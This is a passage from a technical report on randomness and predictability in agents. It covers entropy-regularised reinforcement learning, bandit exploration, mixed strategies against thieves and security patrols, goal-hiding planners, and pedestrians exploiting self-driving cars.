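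### Easier optimisation

Randomness can help even when an agent has nothing left to discover. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, trained an agent on a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a poorer one in another. They calculated the exact gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises expected reward fastest, so the agent didn't need to sample. About 25% of starting points still led to the poorer reward. When they added an entropy bonus and gradually reduced it, no starting points led there.

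The two-action example shows part of the reason. Suppose a softmax policy picks the better action only once in 1,000 choices. The slope of expected reward is p(1 − p) × 0.1, where p is the probability of the better action, or about 0.0001. A small adjustment therefore hardly changes the expected reward, and the policy learns very slowly. With an entropy bonus at α = 0.1, the slope is about eight times as steep. On the grid, Ahmed and colleagues also found that bad policies separated the two solutions, and that more random policies provided a path between them along which reward did not fall.

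They then trained simulated walking robots with different fixed amounts of randomness and tested them with the randomness switched off. In Hopper and Walker, the more random policies tolerated larger learning steps and ended with 2 to 8 times the reward of the least random ones. In HalfCheetah, all the policies ended with similar rewards, and randomness had little effect on the shape of the problem. The researchers warn that they had too few runs for fine comparisons.

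Other results for HalfCheetah suggest the opposite. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews a 2021 comparison in which most forms of regularisation performed similarly, but constraints on entropy did help in HalfCheetah. The paper concludes that the value of a bonus depends on the initial policy and the task's dynamics, so a policy that starts out random enough may not need one.

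### Robustness to disturbances

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, consider an adversary that sees a policy's probabilities and then changes the rewards to hurt the agent, within a fixed budget. They prove that the agent's worst-case reward equals, up to a constant, the entropy-regularised objective, which is its ordinary reward plus its entropy bonus.

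In the two-action example, the adversary can lower the values by δ₁ and δ₂, subject to exp(δ₁/α) + exp(δ₂/α) ≤ 2. With α = 0.1, it can lower one value by nearly 0.07, but only if it raises the other a lot. An agent that always takes the better action is left with 0.931, because the adversary knows which value to lower. An agent that tosses a fair coin is left with 0.950, and the softmax agent with 0.962, the most that any policy can guarantee.

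Eysenbach and Levine also prove that a more random policy has a guarantee against larger changes to the environment's transitions, but only if the agent trains on a modified, more pessimistic reward. This reward includes a bonus for the entropy of the next state given the action, which is the quantity that PARL penalises. A robot trained on this reward would therefore have a reason to drive over slippery cells, which a PARL robot would avoid. If the noise is the same everywhere, the bonus is constant and can be ignored.

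The researchers also tested robustness in simulation. A robot trained without an entropy bonus always pushed a puck to its goal by the same route, and almost always hit an obstacle added after training. A SAC robot used many routes, some of which went around the obstacle. When inserting a peg into a hole, both kinds of agent nearly always succeeded after small shifts of the hole. When the researchers searched for the worst shift of 1.5 or 2 cm, only the SAC agent still succeeded. Both failed at larger shifts.

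An agent's robustness depends partly on how heavily its training rewards entropy. When Eysenbach and Levine knocked the puck aside during a run, only the agent with the largest entropy weight, α, could cope with big disturbances. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents rewarded for random actions can still fail badly when one large obstacle blocks a high-reward path. Random actions may produce many small variations on a route without leading the agent to a different one.

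### What remains after training

An observer who meets a robot only after training may never see the randomness it trained with. Haarnoja and colleagues tested SAC by always taking the policy's mean action, which usually earned more reward than sampling actions did, and they recommend making the final policy deterministic for best performance. Randomness helps the agent explore and makes optimisation easier during training, and the agent can keep what it learned when the randomness is removed.

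Part of the robustness may also remain in a deterministic version of the agent. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), agents trained with a larger α on a pendulum and on Hopper earned less reward, but their most likely actions became more cautious, because an agent that values freedom of choice avoids states where only a few actions are safe. Hopper, for example, learned a smaller but more robust gait. In the puck experiment, however, the agent got past the obstacle by varying its route, and a deterministic version would have only one route to try.

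Taking the most likely action doesn't break an exact tie either. According to *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), training with enough entropy produces policies that treat symmetric options alike, even if the agents later take only their most likely actions. If the two sides of the planter are mirror images, they remain equally likely, so the engineer has to add a rule for choosing one.

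### When the bonus misleads

An entropy bonus can also make an agent prefer bad outcomes. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a small problem. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state, and any other number takes it to a bad one. It then picks a second number from the same range. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1, and any other number loses 20. In the bad state, every number loses 1.

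The agent should go to the good state and then pick a number near zero. But with α = 1, and ignoring the slight discount in the original version, the bad state has the higher value. There the agent can choose freely from an interval of length 2, which has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, so reward plus entropy comes to −0.31. In the good state it has to stay within an interval of length 0.2, which has an entropy of ln 0.2, or −1.61, so the total is −0.61. Under the exact solution, the agent therefore goes to the bad state nearly six times in ten. When tested, SAC learned to aim for the bad state, while PPO learned to aim for the good one. More training would not help SAC, because it has already found what its objective rewards. A smaller α would help, and at 0.5 the good state has the higher value again.

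Zhang and colleagues also prove that one can add states to any problem that leave its best policy unchanged but make the entropy-regularised solution as bad as the worst policy. This proves that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. In simulation, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better on Hopper, at balancing a two-link arm and at getting around a wall that blocked the direct path to a goal.

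SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so these comparisons alone can't establish that entropy is the cause. The researchers therefore modified SAC to ignore the entropy bonus wherever it greatly changed the values of the available actions. The modified agent did better with both the vehicle and the quadrotor, which is much stronger evidence for their explanation.

Entropy doesn't explain every failure of SAC. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) traced its poor results on simulated legged robots to badly chosen action limits, mishandled time limits and slow learning about delayed rewards. After they fixed these problems, SAC with its entropy bonus matched PPO on four-legged robots and beat it on humanoids. They credit exploration for the humanoid result, although their PPO agents also received a small entropy bonus. They found that making the initial actions much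 less random made learning faster and more stable. They consider it an open question when entropy helps and when it hurts.

### Random actions and varied states

Some exploration methods reward variety in the states an agent visits instead of randomness in its actions. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) defines entropy over how often the agent visits each state, and Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, present a way to maximise it without repeated trial runs. The two kinds of entropy affect an observer very differently. Suppose she knows a robot's policy and can see its position:

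| Robot | Entropy of next action (bits) | Entropy of cells visited (bits) | Wrong guesses of next action | Wrong guesses of next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives one way round a ring of 100 cells | 0 | 6.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin at each step to choose a direction round the ring | 1 | 6.6 | 50% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin in a corner to choose which wall to push against | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

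Random actions cause her to make errors, though in the corner those errors are only about actions. Variety in the states doesn't by itself cause errors. In an example from *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (2023), the best trajectory is an orderly sweep that visits every state once.

An agent can make itself harder to predict by using the environment's randomness as well as its own. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) maximises the entropy of an agent's whole path while the agent carries out a task. In one test, a method that randomised only the agent's actions could not make paths less predictable than this approach did, because it did not use the noise in the environment.

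### Expected on average, surprising each time

The observer-aware planners described earlier assume that the observer expects a softmax policy with some temperature τ. If α equals τ, an entropy-regularised agent choosing between the two actions worth 1.0 and 0.9 matches her 73/27 forecast exactly. She still loses 27% of her bets if she always bets on the likelier action, and her expected surprise is 0.84 bits per choice. An agent that always takes the better action doesn't match her forecast, but it surprises her by only 0.45 bits per choice, and she wins every bet.

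This is also why, in Lepers and colleagues' partly hidden maze, the agent that followed the softmax policy the observer assumed was harder for her to predict than the ordinary optimal agent.

Over a longer task, an entropy-regularised agent may not match the observer's forecast even on average. She applies a softmax to values calculated as if the agent will act optimally later on, whereas the agent's own values also include future entropy bonuses. In the problem from Zhang and colleagues, an observer with τ = 1 would expect the agent to go to the good state with probability 0.88, but it goes there with probability of about 0.4.

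The delivery robot could face a similar choice between a ten-step corridor and the empty room from earlier in the report, which has 252 shortest paths across it, each ten steps long. The observer sees two routes of equal length and expects the robot to take each half the time. If α is small enough that longer paths don't matter, the entropy-regularised robot takes every shortest path with equal probability, so it enters the room 252 times out of 253. A robot planning to be predictable would take the corridor.

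## When being forecast pays and when it is exploited

Suppose a thief who wants the delivery robot's parcel has been watching the robot and has to choose which side of the planter to wait on. If the robot always goes left, the pedestrian can keep right and pass it smoothly, but the thief can wait on the left and rob it. Both make the same forecast from the same knowledge, so whether the robot should be predictable depends on what the observer will do with the forecast.

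### A bet on the robot's choice

A small model shows how much turns on this. The robot goes left with probability p. The observer knows p and bets on the likelier side, so the bet is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). The robot receives b if the bet is right and nothing if it is wrong, which gives it an expected payoff of

b · max(p, 1 − p)

With the pedestrian, b is positive, and the robot does best by always going the same way. With the thief, b is negative, and the best choice is p = 1/2, which halves the robot's expected loss.

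The two sides may also differ in value. Suppose going left is worth v more than going right, and the robot loses c whenever the thief bets correctly. For any probability p of going left that is at least 1/2, the robot's expected payoff is p(v − c). If v is larger than c, the robot should always go left and accept the thefts. If v is smaller, it should toss a fair coin. A 70/30 split never beats the better of these two policies. An entropy-regularised robot would instead shift its odds gradually as v grows, because its policy is a softmax.

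Often the robot won't know who is watching. Suppose a correct forecast by a pedestrian avoids a delay worth 1, and a correct forecast by a thief causes a loss of 400. The average value of b is then negative if more than one observer in 401 is a thief. If one in 300 is a thief, the robot should toss a coin, even though the other 299 people then can't predict what it will do.

### Coordination games and matching pennies

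The observer in this model only places a bet. Game theorists treat both sides as players and look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

The pedestrian and the robot are playing a coordination game. Each gets 1 if they choose different sides of the planter and 0 if they choose the same side. The game has two equilibria without randomness, one for each way of passing. In a third equilibrium, each picks a side by tossing a fair coin, and they block each other half the time. Neither can improve on this alone, because either side works equally well when the other is choosing at random. Both would be better off if one became predictable and the other adapted.

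The thief and the robot are playing matching pennies. In the traditional version, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always want to switch. The only equilibrium is a mixed strategy in which each player picks heads or tails at random with equal probability.

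If the thief tosses a fair coin, the robot gains nothing by randomising, because both sides are equally dangerous. It randomises so that the thief can't do better than tossing a coin. Algorithms for adversarial bandits, in which an opponent sets the learner's rewards, randomise for much the same reason.

The robot doesn't need true randomness for this. The scrambled order number from earlier in the report would work as well as a coin flip, as long as the thief can't unscramble it.

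### Committing to a choice, or to a set of odds

In the betting model, the robot chooses p before the observer acts. Economists call a player in this position a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in the 1930s analysed a firm that sets its output before its rival does. Thomas Schelling later argued that a player can gain by giving up options, provided the other side knows it. If the company builds a robot that can only pass on the left and paints an arrow on the lid to show this, the pedestrian can tell which of the two good equilibria to play, but the thief can also tell which way the robot will go.

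A leader can also commit to probabilities, and security patrols work this way. Suppose a guard can watch one of two gates each night. A thief who finds the main gate unguarded takes goods worth 4, and at the side gate he takes goods worth 1. If the guard is at the gate he picks, he gets nothing. The expected loss per night is:

| Guard's schedule | Thief knows only the odds | Thief also knows tonight's gate |
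|---|---|---|
| Main gate every night | 1 | 1 |
| Main gate on half the nights | 2 | 2.5 |
| Main gate on 80% of nights | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The 80/20 schedule is best if the thief knows only the odds. Both gates are then worth 0.8 to him on average, so learning the odds doesn't help him. The guard must keep each night's draw secret, because if the draws leak, the fixed schedule becomes the best of the three.

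The most random schedule has 1 bit of entropy, compared with 0.72 for the 80/20 schedule, but it does worst in both columns because it leaves the valuable gate open too often. An agent that only maximises entropy can therefore do worse against an opponent than one that never randomises.

Publishing the odds can even help the guard. Suppose a thief loses 4 if he meets the guard and gets 0 if he stays at home. If the guard watches the main gate on 60% of nights, the thief can expect −0.8 at the main gate and −1 at the side gate. A thief who knows the odds stays at home, while one who doesn't may try to break in. But once the thief stays at home, the company will be tempted to save the guard's wages by ending the patrols. The deterrent works only if the thief believes the patrols will continue. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using software called ARMOR to randomise its road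 checkpoints and dog patrols in a similar way.

### A predictor who punishes coin-tossers

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. A woman faces two boxes and may take both or only the second. The first box holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if a being with a perfect record has predicted she will take it alone, and nothing if he has predicted she will take both. Philosophers disagree about what she should do, because the money is already in place when she chooses.

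Nozick also stipulated that the being leaves the second box empty if he predicts that she will consciously randomise. Without a rule like this, a person could profit by randomising. Suppose the being simply bet on her more likely choice, and she took only the second box with probability 0.51. He would always put the million in, and she would also collect the $1,000 the other 49% of the time. Her average would be $1,000,490, slightly more than someone who always takes one box gets. Under Nozick's rule, her average is $490.

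The being penalises the attempt to randomise, whether or not he could have predicted the result. One of Nozick's examples is a person who lets her choice depend on whether the next object she sees is blue. A being who knew what she was about to see could predict her choice, but he would still leave the box empty. In the betting model, by contrast, the robot's gains and losses depend only on whether the observer guesses correctly.

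### Planning paths that are hard to guess

A robot crossing a city makes hundreds of choices, unlike the thieves and guards in these games, who make one at a time. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, by Savas, Ornik and colleagues, presents a planner that makes a whole path as unpredictable as possible while keeping the probability of completing a task at or above β, a minimum the user sets. The user writes the task in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always avoid the red cells, and eventually reach the target and stay there".

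The entropy of the path is

H = Σ_s ξ(s) L(s)

where L(s) is the local entropy of state s, as in PARL, and ξ(s) is the expected number of visits to s. PARL lowers the average local entropy, and this planner raises the total. It therefore runs into a problem like that of the predictable agent that never reached its goal. If an agent can return to a place by different routes, it can keep wandering and add entropy without limit. Savas and colleagues deal with this by capping the expected time to finish. The remaining problem is convex, so a computer can solve it efficiently without getting stuck in a poor solution.

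They measure the result with a modelled observer who knows the task and the exact probability of every move. At each step she asks yes-or-no questions about the agent's next state, starting with the likeliest, until she knows where it went. If the possible next states have probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₙ, she needs on average

p₁ + 2p₂ + … + (n − 1)pₙ₋₁ + (n − 1)pₙ

questions. The last two terms have the same factor because after n − 1 wrong guesses she knows the answer.

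In the empty room from earlier in the report, with a limit of ten steps, the most uncertain plan is to take each of the 252 shortest paths with equal probability. The path's entropy is log₂ 252, or just under 8 bits, and the observer needs 8.3 questions per crossing. She needs 7.5 questions if the robot tosses a fair coin at every tie, and none if it always follows the same wall.

A choice between two cells always counts as exactly one question, whether the odds are 50/50 or 99/1, even though the second is much easier for an observer to bet on. The robot's destination is also predictable under this plan. All 252 paths finish at the exit, so a thief can wait there without forecasting the route.

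Savas and colleagues' tests show that the agent gives up speed to be unpredictable. On a slippery grid where the task takes at least 14 steps on average, an agent with a limit of 14 steps kept to the shortest paths, while one with a limit of 60 spread over much more of the grid. On another grid, they added up to four cells that the agent had to visit in order, within 33 steps. With three or four of these cells, the agent had to follow an S-shaped path, and the observer needed far fewer questions than with two or fewer.

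They also generated a random problem with 200 states, in which the best possible chance of success was 0.75. When they let the agent's chance fall to 0.5, the observer needed about twice as many questions as she did with BRLP, an earlier method that Paruchuri and colleagues designed for security. That is a clear improvement over BRLP, but the agent succeeds a third less often than it could.

Savas, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove that poor sensors never raise the highest entropy, or unpredictability, an agent can achieve. An agent that sees its true state can randomise to imitate the mistakes of an agent with poor sensors, so it can produce any distribution of paths that the other agent can, with the same expected reward.

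None of these agents faces an opponent who acts on the forecast. The planner treats all uncertainty as equally valuable, as the 50/50 guard mistakenly did. Savas, Ornik and colleagues suggest a two-player version as future work.

### Revealing or hiding a goal with one number

Sometimes an opponent cares less about the agent's next step than about where it is going. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, train an agent, Alice, who knows which of several goals will earn a reward. A second agent, Bob, has to work it out by watching her. Alice trains alone, without a model of Bob, to maximise

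E[reward] + β I(A; G | S)

Here β is a weight, unrelated to the planner's β above. The term I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between Alice's action and her goal, given her state. It measures how much someone who can see her state can learn about her goal from her action. Alice earns more by revealing her goal when β is positive, which amounts to legibility, and by hiding it when β is negative.

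In a single state, this information equals the entropy of her average policy over all goals, minus the average entropy of her policies for each goal. Suppose the goals are in the top left and top right corners of a grid, both equally likely, and Alice starts at the bottom of the middle column:

| Alice's first move | Entropy if the observer knows the goal (bits) | Information about the goal (bits) |
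|---|---|---|
| Sideways, towards the goal | 0 | 1 |
| Up, whatever the goal | 0 | 0 |
| Left or right by coin toss, whatever the goal | 1 | 0 |

Alice hides her goal as well by going up as she would by tossing a coin, and going up makes her perfectly predictable. An agent that wants to conceal its destination may not need randomness if it can behave the same way for every goal. This doesn't work in matching pennies, because the opponent wins by predicting the action itself.

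Strouse and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid with goals in the two top corners. With β at 0.025, Alice went sideways first. With β at −0.025, she went up as far as she could before turning, which took no more steps. They then trained ten new Bobs to follow each Alice and kept the best. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she revealed it. When Alice was trained with no regulariser, he did nearly as well as when she revealed the goal.

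Hiding her goal didn't put Alice at a disadvantage on that grid, so the researchers built a game in which it did. Alice and Bob each need a key to open the right one of two doors, and Bob starts closer to the doors. Alice can fetch a key that fits only one door, which immediately reveals her goal, or take a longer route to a master key that opens both. When Alice had no reason to hide, she never took the master key, and Bob beat or tied with her almost every time. With β at −0.25, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and Bob then won or tied much less than half the time. She didn't learn this strategy in the other runs, so the method doesn't seem very reliable when hiding requires a sacrifice.

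Without a model of Bob, Alice can't tell how much he will understand. Strouse and colleagues note that the information is an upper bound on what Bob learns, because a Bob with limited abilities may fail to decode the signal. The regulariser also wouldn't affect the coin toss at the planter, because the pedestrian already knows the goal.

Strouse and colleagues also cite Tsitsiklis and Xu, who derived a trade-off between how long an agent delays reaching its goal and how well an adversary can predict that goal. They prove this assuming that reaching the goal is the agent's only reward and that the adversary considers all the goals nearly equally likely.

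A planner can also hide its goal from a hostile observer or reveal it to a friendly one by controlling how many possible goals its signals fit. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) considers an observer who receives only partial signals, such as a sensor reading whenever a robot's gripper holds a block. Its algorithm looks for a plan whose signals fit at least k goals if the observer is hostile, and at most j if the observer is friendly. For example, a robot that builds either chairs or tables can reveal that it is building a chair by handling the seat, whereas handling the legs would fit both goals.

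A plan that fits k goals may still reveal the true one. An observer who can run the same planner once for each goal may find that only one goal would have produced the signals she received. Alice's walk up the middle column would still hide her goal, because she makes the same moves for either one. A planner that chooses at random among several ambiguous plans might also keep the goal hidden.

### Friends and enemies in the same room

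The robot with one thief among 300 observers had to treat everyone alike, but it could do better if the thief and the pedestrians were standing in different places. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* describes DUBIOUS, a planner for this situation. Each observer sees one region of the floor and has a motive between −1 (hostile) and 1 (friendly). The planner tries to maximise legibility for friendly observers and illegibility, defined as one minus legibility, for hostile ones. It weights each observer's score by the strength of their motive. The robot can head for a decoy goal while a hostile observer is watching, or stay out of that observer's sight.

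The scores below are legibility as each modelled observer experiences it:

| What the observers see | Path | Friendly observer | Hostile observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions overlap in part | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Regions overlap in part | DUBIOUS, avoiding the hostile region | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friendly region (weight 1) inside the hostile one (weight 0.25) | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| Friendly region (weight 1) inside the hostile one (weight 0.25) | DUBIOUS, with a decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
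| Hostile region (weight 1) inside the friendly one (weight 0.25) | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| Hostile region (weight 1) inside the friendly one (weight 0.25) | DUBIOUS, with a decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

When the robot can avoid the region its enemy watches, it helps its friend and reveals nothing to its enemy. When one observer's region lies inside the other's, the friend loses about as much as the enemy does, because both see much the same motion and reason about it in the same way.

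In the middle case, DUBIOUS does worse than a straight line by its own standard. The weighted scores add up to 0.57 for the straight path and 0.54 for the planned one. The method searches by random variation and optimises a somewhat different cost function, so it can start from the better path and still end on a worse one.

The planner must also be given in advance which observers are hostile and what each can see. The researchers acknowledge that a hostile observer who meets the same trick repeatedly may learn to recognise it. They suggest the robot could vary its decoys, which would return it to a mixed strategy.

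### Cars that always stop

A pedestrian can exploit a self-driving car without meaning any harm. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) analyses crosswalks as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crosswalk, the car and the pedestrian each do better if the other waits, but a collision is far worse for the pedestrian than for the car.

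Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 by crossing before a car, gets 0 by waiting and loses 1,000 if the car hits her. If the car fails to stop with probability q, her expected gain from crossing is (1 − q) − 1,000q, which is positive only when q is below about 0.1%. She therefore waits for a human driver who fails to stop for one pedestrian in 500, but steps out in front of a self-driving car that fails to stop for one in 10,000, and the car has to brake.

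Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians can cross in front of an autonomous car with impunity wherever it has room to brake, because they know it will detect them and obey the law. Careful human drivers benefit from being hard to tell apart from drunk or distracted ones. A player can win at chicken by being known never to swerve, but a manufacturer can't commit a car to never yielding. The car's predictability also gives pedestrians "an incentive to act unpredictably", since stepping out without warning may be enough to make it slow down.

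The betting model misses part of this because it assigns the same payoff b to every correct forecast, whereas the car's payoff depends on which behaviour is forecast. At the crosswalk, the car gains if the pedestrian correctly forecasts that it will drive on and loses time if she correctly forecasts that it will stop for her.

Millard-Ball imagined gridlocked city centres in 2050, with children playing basketball in the street. He suggested that planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or welcome the change and give the streets to pedestrians. There is little evidence from cars now on the road, though some of it fits his argument. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo has been making its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a product director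 there, said that cars become disruptive when they are too passive, and that the change was necessary to expand in San Francisco. His account shows that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, but they can do so without anyone deliberately taking advantage of them.

InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* has a plainer case of exploitation. A driver named Rojas says she goes first at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop. This is only one person's account, and because she is in a car, she risks much less than a pedestrian would if she is wrong.

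*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports a controlled test with a physical vehicle, in which pedestrians' yielding followed the S-shaped curve predicted by a game-theory model called Sequential Chicken. This is evidence that people weigh such encounters roughly as the model describes, but not that they take more risks with a driverless car than with a human driver.

Other problems between people and self-driving cars seem more like the coordination game at the planter. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes earlier observations of self-driving cars in real traffic, where a car's hesitant stops and starts led to stand-offs in which nobody could tell who would go first. Such a car would do better if others could forecast it, and it doesn't yield predictably enough for anyone to exploit.

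A pedestrian who counts on every car to stop may also be mistaken. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls between Waymo's cars and pedestrians and cyclists, although the company's data show far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. Even a correct forecast can go out of date. The Wall Street Journal describes a man named Schreiber who was surprised when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its path on a crosswalk. He guessed correctly that the company had changed the programming. The new behaviour may be no more random than the old, but people who learned to predict the cars before the update have to learn again.

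## Whether exploration must make behaviour random

The robot must sometimes pass the planter on the right to discover that a crew has widened that side, but that doesn't mean it has to pick those trips at random. Researchers usually use a multi-armed bandit to study whether exploration must be random. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs it doesn't know. The answer depends on whether the payoffs follow fixed odds or are set by someone who can predict the learner's choices.

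### Options with fixed odds

Suppose each side of the planter has a fixed chance of being clear. A clear run is worth 1 and a blocked run 0. The learner's regret is how much less it collects than it would have by always taking the better side. To keep regret low, the learner has to try both sides, but try the worse one less and less often.

Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules do this by being optimistic about options the learner knows little about. A common version gives each option the score

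average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of trips so far and n is the number on which the robot took that option. The robot takes the option with the higher score. If it has gone left 90 times with an average of 0.8, and right 10 times with an average of 0.6, the scores are 1.12 and 1.56, so it goes right. If the right-hand average stays at 0.6, it will go right 25 times in a row before the left-hand score is higher again. No step involves chance, as long as there is a fixed rule for ties. Komiyama, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Replicability is Asymptotically Free in Multi-armed Bandits*, count UCB among the rules whose long-run regret is as low as any rule can achieve.

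An observer with the robot's full record can calculate the same scores and forecast every choice. Without the record, she would find the choices much harder to forecast, and they may look random to her even though a UCB robot never chooses at random. Just before the last of those 25 trips, the scores are 1.133 and 1.127. One different outcome on the right would have moved its average by about 0.03, easily enough to change the next choice. Komiyama and colleagues warn that a slight change in the first few payoffs can alter everything a bandit algorithm does afterwards.

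She can still forecast roughly how often it goes each way. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2021) proves that, with two options, each option's share of the choices under UCB settles at a definite value. If the payoffs differ by much more than √(ln t / t), where t is the number of trips, nearly all trips go to the better side. If they differ by much less, the split is about even. This threshold is 0.03 after 10,000 trips. Thompson sampling, a popular random rule, draws a plausible payoff for each option from its current beliefs and chooses the option with the highest draw. In simulations with two identical options, *From Finite to Countable-Armed Bandits* (2021) found that UCB's shares clustered around one half, while Thompson sampling's behaved very differently.

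Optimism also works in full Markov decision processes. The R-max algorithm treats any state it hasn't visited often enough as if it gave the highest possible reward, which leads it to explore those states. Gupta and Srivastava (2022), in *Deterministic Sequencing of Exploration and Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning*, object that optimistic algorithms are not robust to errors in what they have learned.

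Random rules can also have good guarantees. When payoffs depend linearly on known features of the options, *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* (2025) proves that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds for a family of random rules. It also cites examples in which Thompson sampling's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Replicable Bandits* (Esfandiari, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2022) calls randomisation "crucial" for balancing exploration against reward. This seems too strong when the odds are fixed, since the paper also lists UCB, a deterministic rule, as achieving the best possible regret.

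### Payoffs set by an opponent

Now suppose the thief knows the robot's rule and chooses where to wait before each trip. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives a short proof that every deterministic rule then fails. The thief works out which side the robot will take and waits there, so the robot loses every parcel. One of the two sides was empty on at least half of the trips, so always taking that side would have lost at most half the parcels. With K sides and one thief, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that the best side loses parcels on at most one trip in K. UCB does well when the odds are fixed, but it fails against this thief because the history of play determines its choices, as *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) points out.

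The comparison makes the fixed choice look slightly better than it is, because it holds the thief's past choices constant. A thief facing a robot that always went left would have waited on the left. The robot can actually gain the same thing by randomising as a player does in matching pennies, which is to lose half the time instead of always.

Exponential weights is one rule that achieves this. It multiplies an option's weight by 1 + ε whenever that option pays 1, then draws a choice in proportion to the weights. This is a softmax over past payoffs, with ε setting the temperature. Exp3 is a version for a learner that sees only the payoff of the option it took. Hartline's bounds give the following regret over 10,000 trips past the planter:

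| Rule | What the robot learns after each trip | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Any deterministic rule | Either side or both | At least 5,000 in the worst case |
| Exponential weights | What both sides would have paid | At most 167 on average |
| Random head starts, then always the leader | What both sides would have paid | At most 260 on average, if the payoffs were fixed in advance |
| Exp3 | Only what its own side paid | At most 310 on average |

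In Hartline's proof, the learner sees the reward every option would have given, so it has nothing to explore, yet it still loses every round. The linear loss therefore comes from an opponent predicting its choices, and a learner that already knew everything about the street would suffer the same loss.

The third rule in the table randomises only once. It gives each side a random head start before the first trip, then always takes the side with the higher total. Hartline notes that the bound for this rule applies to payoffs fixed in advance, and that a learner facing an opponent who reacts should draw new head starts every round. Otherwise the thief might work out the head starts from the robot's choices.

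Randomness can also help with exploration itself, as it does in Exp3. If the robot goes right with probability 0.05 and the way is clear, it records a payoff of 20 for the right-hand side, and it records 0 for that side whenever it goes left. The record is correct on average whatever the thief does, provided he must choose before the draw. To stop these estimates getting too large, Hartline's version picks a side uniformly at random on a small share of trips. Over 10,000 trips that share is about 5%, so the robot always has at least a 2.6% chance of picking each side. An observer who knows which side is clearly better may therefore lose only a few bets in a hundred.

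### Exploring on a schedule

A robot can also separate exploration from ordinary work. *Deterministic Sequencing of Exploration and Exploitation for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2011) describes a method that fixes in advance which rounds are for exploring, so anyone with the schedule knows when they will happen. With fixed odds and no extreme payoffs, the number of exploratory rounds needs to grow only with the logarithm of the total number of rounds for regret to grow at the best possible rate. Going from a thousand trips to a million would only double the exploratory trips.

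Gupta and Srivastava extend the idea to Markov decision processes. They argue that "announced exploration" may be a better experience for people than exploration that can happen at any moment, and compare it to a web service that occasionally surveys its users. Their agent alternates between exploring and using what it has learned, and the periods between explorations grow exponentially. People would know when to expect odd behaviour, but they couldn't predict what it would be, because the agent picks every action uniformly at random while exploring.

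A fixed schedule is safe only if nothing else follows the same schedule. If the robot tries the right on every tenth trip, a thief can block the right on those trips, and the robot will conclude that the right is always blocked. This could also happen by accident, since a robot that makes ten trips a day might always try the right at rush hour. An irregular schedule would help, and if it were published, it wouldn't surprise anyone who had read it.

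### Curiosity without chance

At a temperature of zero, a softmax policy stops exploring. Still and Precup, in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, derive a policy that doesn't stop. Their agent values reward, but it also values behaviour that makes its current state and action informative about its next state. As the temperature falls to zero, the agent picks the action a that maximises

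D(P(·|x, a) ‖ p) + αQ(x, a)

Here P(·|x, a) is the distribution of the next state after action a in state x, and p is the distribution of next states averaged over the agent's usual behaviour. D is the KL divergence, and α sets the weight on reward.

When an action leads to a certain next state y, the first term is −log p(y), so it is large for states the agent rarely reaches. Suppose going left leads to a state that makes up half of the agent's usual next states, and going right leads to one that makes up 5%. The terms are then 1 bit and 4.3 bits. If going left is worth 1.0 and going right 0.9, the agent goes right whenever α is below about 33. As the agent goes right more often, that state becomes less rare and the incentive to go right weakens.

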